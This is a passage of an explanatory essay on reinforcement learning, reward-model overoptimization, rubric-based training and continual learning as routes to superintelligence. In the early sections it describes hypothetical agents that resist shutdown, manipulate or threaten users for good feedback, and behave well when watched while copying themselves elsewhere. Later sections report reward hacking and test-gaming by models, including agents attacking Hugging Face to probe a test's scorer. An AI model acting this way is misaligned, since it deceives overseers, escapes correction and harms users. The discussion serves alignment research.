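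A neural network could learn a more complicated rule, such as ignoring steps above 10,000 or penalising unnecessary drugs. But the user has to notice a trick before their feedback can discourage it. An agent rewarded for measured outcomes can discover good plans that an expert would have missed, as well as bad plans that nobody thought to rule out.

### Whether such an agent would have acceptable motives

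Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of RL agents, suggested the shaken step tracker example. He agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents trained mainly by experience will become very capable, but in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their scheme would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

Byrnes imagines the network choosing among reward functions that combine 100 measurements. If each of these functions would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously, a better way of choosing among them doesn't help. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". For example, an agent rewarded for a user's fitness could earn more reward by forcing the user to exercise and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the agent a reason to get good feedback through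 threats or manipulation.

Today, developers who see an agent misbehave can change its reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle to get around. Such an agent might behave well under observation while arranging to copy itself elsewhere, after which correcting the reward would be too late.

Even a faultless reward might not give the agent the intended goal. An agent chooses between plans using its value function, which is a learned prediction of reward and can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug, which would strongly activate the brain's reward system, but which many people never try because they don't want to become addicted. They act on their learned values instead of pursuing the built-in reward. That is sensible for them, but a programmer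 who had written the reward would find it hard to predict.

Byrnes thinks that human data gives language models some protection against behaving badly. In pretraining, a model that sees people writing kindly learns to write kindly, without any reward for kindness. An agent that learns from experience would observe kindness as a fact about people, and would copy it only if doing so earned reward. If he is right, a developer who trains without human data loses a source of decent behaviour as well as knowledge. He believes that a suitable reward function probably exists, perhaps resembling whatever makes most people care about others, but says that nobody knows how to write it.

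Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that keeps learning could be safer because it could notice when its behaviour worries people and change what it does. Its reward could also change over time. In the standard thought experiment, an agent told to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources, but under their scheme, signs of human concern would change its reward long before then. People similarly revise the goals they set one another when they see someone gaming those goals. Silver and Sutton accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

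Their argument is reasonable for mistakes that people can see and still reverse, but it doesn't cover Byrnes's case of an agent that hides its intentions or resists correction. Byrnes gives examples to support his claim that every available reward function is dangerous, but examples can't establish that for all of them. No agent of this kind exists yet, so neither side can test its prediction directly.

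One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway before they could build extremely capable agents. Byrnes doubted that this would help with future RL agents, but he expected AI companies to fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon and without new ideas. The cheating that METR later found in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests the problem is harder than he thought, even in language models.

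In a follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that reward hacking will become a serious problem again because programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language. But a reward function can include a language model that reads instructions such as "the advice must suit this patient". Developers already train models against such judges, and researchers have measured the results.

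### How far a model can be trained against a learned judge

A reward model is trained on a limited number of human comparisons. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and some score well only because the reward model rates them incorrectly.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in a simulation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters, so its score counted as the true reward. The researchers used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the results. When they trained a language model against a small reward model, the small model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell.

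Under RL, the true reward relative to the start followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ln d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1$$

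At that point, the reward equals $\beta d$. The table uses invented constants, with $\alpha$ set to 1.

| Distance *d* | True reward if β = 0.4 | True reward if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4.5 | 1.8 (peak) | 2.5 |
| 10.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 (peak) |
| 12.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| 28 | −9.3 | 0.0 |

Whatever the constants, the formula implies that a model has lost its entire gain once it has moved *e*, or about 2.7, times as far from the original model as it had at the peak. If it moves further, it is worse than before training. In the experiments, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, so larger reward models helped by lowering $\beta$. A penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one in GRPO, worked no better than stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

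Normally distributed random errors in the reward model wouldn't make the true reward fall. If such errors varied as much as true quality does, half of every gain in score would be real, so the true reward would still grow, but more slowly. The fall therefore suggests that training finds answers on which the reward model is unusually wrong.

This 2022 result used small models and simulated raters, but later work has extended it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the true reward. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

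Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence, or $d^2$. A developer should therefore let the model move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the data. Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to 1 million doubles $\ln M$, which raises the attainable gain by only about 41 percent.

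They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule fitted the results well. But they used no human ratings, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a model by RL. The theory also assumes someone chooses the comparisons in advance. If people kept rating the model's newest answers, they could correct the reward model where it had started to fail, so the rule may be too pessimistic for that case.

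These laws support a weaker version of Silver and Sutton's claim about raters. A fixed set of human judgements allows only limited improvement, and adding more raises the limit slowly. The laws don't show that the limit is at human ability.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

A rubric breaks a judgement into smaller ones. For a parent's question about a child's fever, a rubric might give 5 points for the right dose, 3 for listing signs of an emergency and 2 for asking about other medicines. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the share of points earned. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 0.8. Adding three false warnings to that answer would not change its score unless the rubric penalises them.

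*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used such rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. One version was trained on scores from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another on scores from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies checked the judges' scores.

With the weak judge, the model increasingly learned to earn points it didn't deserve. Among the medical criteria that the judge had newly marked as met at each check, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only one of two requirements.

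Training with the stronger judge did improve the model beyond the training rubrics. On HealthBench, an independent test of medical answers, that model scored 0.316 when training ended and was still improving. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its improvement. Rewards from a good model judge can evidently improve work that can't be checked exactly.

But a better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, only judge models that used the rubric preferred its answers. Judge models that rated the answers without the rubric preferred the original model's, because training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

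*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a sharper split in medical consultations, where training on rubrics raised coverage of the expected content by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28 points, to less than half its original level. Two other judge models, given no rubric, preferred the model without rubric training, one in about two thirds of the pairs and the other in nearly all.

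These verdicts also came from model judges, which could share a bias, for instance against long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their checkers agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but they compared judgments on individual criteria, not overall quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family re-marks the answers every 20 training steps, but the paper cautions that this judge's marks are not ground truth either.

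Better scoring may recover some of what rubrics lose. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality decline while the total score rises, partly because a rubric may have many criteria for one aspect and few for another. They compared answers with each other on each aspect separately, and used overall preferences to infer aspects that the rubric had missed. They report better answers in chat, science and medicine.

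So far, rubrics have only partly extended RL to work that is hard to check. A higher rubric score can include undeserved points and hide a decline in some of the listed qualities, and it doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. Those omissions are a serious problem for anyone hoping to train a model beyond its teachers, since whoever writes a rubric can't list merits that nobody has recognised yet.

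### The shortage of tasks that a model can repeat

A good measure of success isn't enough if a model can use it only a few times. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning thousands of copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. He thinks this matters so much because models learn little from each attempt.

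DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at its problems. If each attempt had been a business plan that took six months to succeed or fail, 1,000 companies working at the same time would have needed about 2,650 years to try them all. The results would also be noisy. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 1,600 trials of each to tell a strategy that works 55 percent of the time from one that works 50 percent of the time. Market conditions would change long before the trials ended.

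Greater sample efficiency would reduce these numbers, but Reed argues that for most work the necessary data doesn't exist. The internet contains advice about negotiating, for example, but few complete records of negotiations from which a model could learn what to do at each step. He compares training on text about a job to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code people publish is itself the work.

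Reed doubts that simulation can fill this gap. A company finds out whether customers want a product by selling it, and nobody, including the customers, fully knows beforehand. A simulated market would contain only its designer's guesses about what customers want. He concludes that AI systems could automate all of AI research and still not quickly become superintelligent in other fields, because they would first have to work throughout the economy and learn from the results.

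Reed presents some of this as a guess. His argument is convincing for politics and business, where success depends on other people's reactions, but weaker for designing a battery, since known physics can predict part of the result and laboratories can test many designs at once. He accepts that superintelligence is possible and is arguing about how quickly it can be reached. If he is right, Silver and Sutton have correctly identified where the missing data must come from, but collecting it will be slow.

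### Evaluating a system that surpasses its evaluators

Genewein and colleagues use the term "evaluation problem" for the lack of a fast, detailed measure of general ability that still works once a system has surpassed people. Human answers no longer provide a standard at that level, and people can't check the work quickly enough. Without such a measure, the researchers think, progress may stall, or systems may improve only at exploiting their tests.

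Automatic evaluators are mostly designed to assess behaviour their designers expected. A group of agents with a lot of computation and no ordinary way to reach its goal will try unusual methods, which the evaluator may not recognise as cheating. Genewein and colleagues cite a case from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

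Genewein and colleagues consider two sources of reward. Developers could generate tests automatically, by having systems compete against each other or by having one system set problems for another. The tests would get harder as the systems improved, as in self-play, but nobody knows how to choose a practical set that measures general intelligence instead of skill at particular games. Alternatively, developers could reward progress on an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery. That is much closer to what people want from a superintelligence, but discoveries are rare, so a system would get little feedback and wait a long time for it.

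The laboratories need a solution, and so do Silver and Sutton, because RL requires a reward wherever its data comes from. LeCun's agent would rely less on reward to learn about the world, but its designers would still have to specify the cost function it uses to choose actions. Byrnes had already made much the same objection to LeCun's 2022 proposal.

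## Whether a system must keep learning after training

For their adaptive reward, Silver and Sutton assume an agent that keeps learning from its user for years. Today's language models stop changing before anyone uses them. Patel called this a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Sutskever agreed some months later. Amodei was more optimistic, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

### What a model keeps from a conversation

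Suppose a bookkeeper tells a chatbot that her firm records train tickets under projects, not travel. The model follows this rule for the rest of the conversation, although its weights (parameters) stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works because each new token depends on everything in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. When the conversation ends, the model loses the rule, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories.

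Developers can work around the loss by having the model keep notes. Training on the bookkeeper's records would instead change the weights, so the rule would affect later answers without taking up context.

| Where the model stores what it learns | What it can retain | How long it lasts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Exact wording and recent events | Until the conversation ends or the window fills | Costs grow with length |
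| Notes or a database | Anything the model can write down | Until someone deletes it | The model must find each note and interpret it again |
| Weights | Facts, habits and skills in compressed form | Until later training overwrites them | New training can damage old abilities |

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Sutton, now the founders of Oak Lab, argued in 2024 that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can only store an approximation of the world and has to keep updating it. For example, a courier might be able to remember only 1,000 of a country's million streets. She does better to learn the streets of the town she is working in, and replace them when she moves, than to memorise the country's 1,000 busiest streets permanently. She benefits from continual learning even if no street ever changes. Their hypothesis also applies to simulators,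 and they told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake".

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that an agent can't outgrow the problem, because an agent of any size is still part of its environment. A trading program, for example, faces other programs as large as itself, which react to its trades.

Change makes the case for continued learning stronger. Suppose the true driving time on a delivery route shifts at random by about a minute a day (a variance of 1), and traffic adds noise with a variance of 20 to each trip. A model that knew the true time when training ended has an expected squared error of *t* after *t* days, so after 100 days it is typically wrong by 10 minutes. A learner can instead move its estimate *m* a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each day's trip *y*:

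$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(y - m)$$

Its expected squared error settles at

$$\frac{1 + 20\alpha^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

which is 5 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. The learner is then typically wrong by about 2.2 minutes, however long the route keeps changing.

But this doesn't show that the weights have to change. A model with fixed weights could make the same calculation every day if it kept *m* in a note. The case for changing weights depends on things that people learn but can't easily write down.

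### What people learn on the job

Patel gives the example of learning the saxophone. A student tries to play, fails and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries. Patel thinks AI systems that can only pass notes from session to session will not do whole jobs as well as people.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he adds that the most valuable training data appear only when people use a model. These data show what an organisation really does, what it wants from the model and which mistakes the model tends to make there. He estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50 percent of their compute to run models for users, which does little to improve the models. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who gets more and more case studies but never an internship. He also thinks that storing lessons in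 its weights would help a model generalise, because it would have to compress them.

Sutskever made a related argument to Patel in November 2025. He said a person isn't an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He described a possible superintelligence as a 15-year-old who knows little but can quickly learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel suggested that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy and merged what they had learned, the result would effectively be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own software.

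Sutskever thinks today's models are far from this because they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but even more so.

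Sutskever's other comparison is with a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Nobody scores each manoeuvre for her, but she can tell at once how badly she is driving, which he attributes to a robust value function. Evolution may explain part of her advantage, since her ancestors needed to see and move well. But it can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming from little data, because those skills are recent. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about the method but could not discuss them, and acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume.

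Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in roughly 110 million words by the age of 15. The K2 Team used 15.1 trillion training tokens, about 100,000 times as many, and Patel puts the ratio at a million. These ratios overstate the difference in learning ability, because a model also learns far more facts, in many languages. Models can also be very sample-efficient within a conversation, as when the bookkeeper had to state her rule only once.

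### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Changing the weights for years requires a network that stays able to learn. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard networks lose this ability. They gave a network thousands of small tasks in a row, using images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 images. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

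On early tasks, networks classified up to 88 percent of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no intermediate layers, and some did worse. Dohare and colleagues call this decline "loss of plasticity". It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

The same problem occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although nothing in its environment had changed. Most of the network's units, the simple elements that pass signals from layer to layer, had gone dormant.

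The researchers' cure, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of resetting to ordinary training:

1. The program keeps a running score *u* of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

where *h* is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights.

2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights.
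3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset doesn't disturb what the network already does.
4. It protects the unit from another reset until training has had time to make it useful.

A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 contributes 0.3, which is its output times the sum of the weights' absolute values (0.5 × 0.6). A dormant unit with an output of 0.001 and the same weights contributes 0.0006, so the program would reset it first. Resets are rare. In one experiment, the program replaced about one of the 512 units in a layer every 200 updates.

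With this method, networks kept their ability to learn across 5,000 image tasks. A simple penalty on large weights also worked on those tasks, but with the robot it shrank the weights so much that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

It is unclear how badly loss of plasticity would affect large language models. Dohare and colleagues say a systematic study would cost too much. In a cheaper test with handwritten digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

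The experiments also leave forgetting unsolved. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. But the researchers tested the ImageNet networks only on the current task, not on earlier ones, and in another experiment they kept training on the old images to avoid forgetting. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that a network that forgets one task while learning another can often do both well if it trains on them together. The network evidently has room for both, so a better way of training might prevent the forgetting.

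### Language models that change during use

AlphaProof's practice during the Mathematical Olympiad already changed its weights, but it had a proof checker to tell it which attempts were right.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a method that needs only demonstrations. One model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question and an expert's worked example, while the student gets only the question and writes an answer. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. This stores in the weights what the model could already do with the example in its context. Because the student learns from answers in its own style, the training should disturb its other abilities less than copying the expert word for word would.

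In SEAL (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a model writes its own training material about a passage, and RL rewards material that improves the model's answers to questions after it trains on it. After training on this material, the model answered 47.0 percent of questions about passages no longer in its context, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passages alone. But as it learned more passages, it forgot some of the earlier ones. Doc-to-LoRA (2026), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses another network to turn a document into a small addition to the model's weights, without the usual training steps.

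These results concern documents, demonstrations and short series of tasks, and don't show a model learning a profession over months. Companies still see a market for models that could. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the startup Engram describes its models as "always training" and aims to put the details of a particular job into their weights.

Developers also have a safety reason to keep weights fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety testers examine a fixed model, so their results hold until the next update. If the model changed with every user, the results could soon become outdated.

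### Whether a long context could be enough

The optimists that Patel describes think labs may never need to update a model's weights during use. New employees often take six months to become productive, so a model might do as well if its context window could hold six months of work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly argues that context and written memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It proposes using RL to make models better at this but doesn't test the idea.

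Storage is one obstacle. A transformer saves intermediate results, called the KV cache, for each token it has read. In a plausible design with 60 layers and 2,048 saved numbers per layer, at two bytes per number, the cache takes up about 0.25 megabytes per token. Six months of work might fill 5 million tokens, or about 1.2 terabytes for a single user. That is more than the one terabyte needed to store the weights of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Newer designs compress the cache heavily, so the limit can be raised, but Patel thinks a store that grows with every experience can't work indefinitely.

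Understanding may be a harder obstacle. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model with fixed weights can't gain from its context what a person gains from years of learning. But he warns against concluding that language models can't reach superintelligence.

In one of Byrnes's thought experiments, a transformer learns to predict an RL agent's moves as the agent progresses from random to skilled play at the video game Breakout. Developers then fix the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects the transformer to match the play it has seen but not to keep discovering better strategies the way the agent would. To keep improving, it would have to reproduce the effects of millions of weight updates, each building on the last, using only its temporary internal activity.

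In another thought experiment, developers remove all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, from a model's training text and put textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. A student learns what a matrix is and can then understand a sentence about eigenvectors, which depend on matrices. But the model has to interpret the whole book again at every token, and its number of layers limits how many steps it can take in a row.

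A commenter replied that a model can get around this limit by writing. The result of a 60-layer model's last layer affects the next token, which the model then processes starting from its first layer, so writing 10,000 tokens allows up to 600,000 layers of processing in sequence. The text carries little information, since one token from *K2-Horizon*'s vocabulary holds at most 18 bits and 10,000 tokens hold about 22 kilobytes. But people learn linear algebra from a book that would fit in a few megabytes. Byrnes answered that the model's notes would be like more pages of the textbook, and no easier for it to understand. The commenter thought RL could teach a model to write explanations it can use, and that automating AI research may require less new understanding than mastering linear algebra from scratch.

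Other commenters cited experiments in which transformers seemed to pick up a learning method from records of RL agents in training. Byrnes objected that the transformers had probably seen the agents' later, better play, so they could have learned good strategies without learning how to improve. One commenter conceded that the main graph from the experiment they had cited didn't settle the question. A cleaner test would cut the records off before the agents became skilled and check whether the transformer surpassed the play it had seen.

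Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment either. Researchers could try a version of it by giving a textbook on information theory, a field that dates from the 1940s, to a model like Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930. If the model failed, though, its small size might be the reason.

Byrnes's argument is more convincing when a system must learn a large body of new, interdependent ideas than when it must learn the rules and habits of an office. Superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues define it, would need such ideas, because it has to beat experts who have ten years to work on a problem and can develop new ideas in that time. But Byrnes's argument applies to a model whose weights never change. Developers already train each new release partly on lessons from the last, so a series of models learns even though each model's weights stay fixed. Byrnes accepts that repeated retraining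 would count as real continual learning, but he doubts that language models left to themselves could use it to acquire concepts that nobody had before.

### Whether data for every job would hold up superintelligence

If models keep learning as slowly as they do now, developers will need a lot of data about each kind of work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) reports that this could delay superintelligence by years. Reed told Transformer that even AI research involves skills for which no data exist, such as managing dozens of research projects at once. He said that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect recording to take months before training could start, and the first attempt to fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments for AI developers, said too few experts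 are available to design good tasks and that rushing the work produces "slop".

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published in September by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, answers that such estimates assume today's learning methods. It expects events to go roughly as follows:

1. AI systems become able to do AI research without people.
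2. Working inside data centres, they rapidly improve AI software and find a learning method that needs no more data than a person does.
3. The method also works on other jobs, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go.
4. Companies collect the modest amount of data still needed. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

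On this account, AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid progress in step 2. Forethought expects data problems to slow that progress, but probably not to make it take more than twice as long.

Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, the step Reed doubts most. The first automated researchers would also learn inefficiently. They would understand current methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no such material would exist for any method they invented. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax" and thinks developers can make up for it, for example by generating many worked examples. Reed suspects that such researchers would be bad at inventing new paradigms in the first place.

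The human brain shows that a much more efficient way of learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would find one quickly. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning. Its argument relies on some combination of more efficient training, better learning in context, synthetic data and new paradigms.

The examples of transfer are also weaker than they look. AlphaZero's games all had exact rules and a perfect simulator, and AlphaStar did very badly without human data. Researchers have used transformers for images and sound as well as text, but often with enormous datasets, so the design transferred without learning efficiently from little data. Dohare and colleagues found that standard methods that work well when training stops can fail when it continues. Forethought's best example is the brain, which evolved for hunting and can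 learn string theory. But the brain went from physical tasks to abstract ones, and a method developed in a data centre would have to go from abstract tasks to physical ones. Forethought suggests testing candidate methods on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, which should expose many failures before anyone relies on the methods.

The 300 years of recordings would consist of 1,000 four-month periods, so none would show a year-long project from start to finish. A surgeon's recordings would show the operation but not whether the patient was well five years later. Old records could supply some of these outcomes if hospitals and companies agreed to share them.

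Forethought's claim that progress would keep accelerating depends on how the handicap from lacking human data changes over time. Suppose that successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If the handicap makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still accelerates. If it makes the first take 1.5 times as long, the second 3 times and the third 6 times, each takes 18 months and progress stops accelerating. Forethought expects the handicap to stay roughly constant, because each new method would arrive without human writing about it and each improvement in data would have to start from scratch. That is plausible, but nobody can measure the handicap until AI systems do most of the research.
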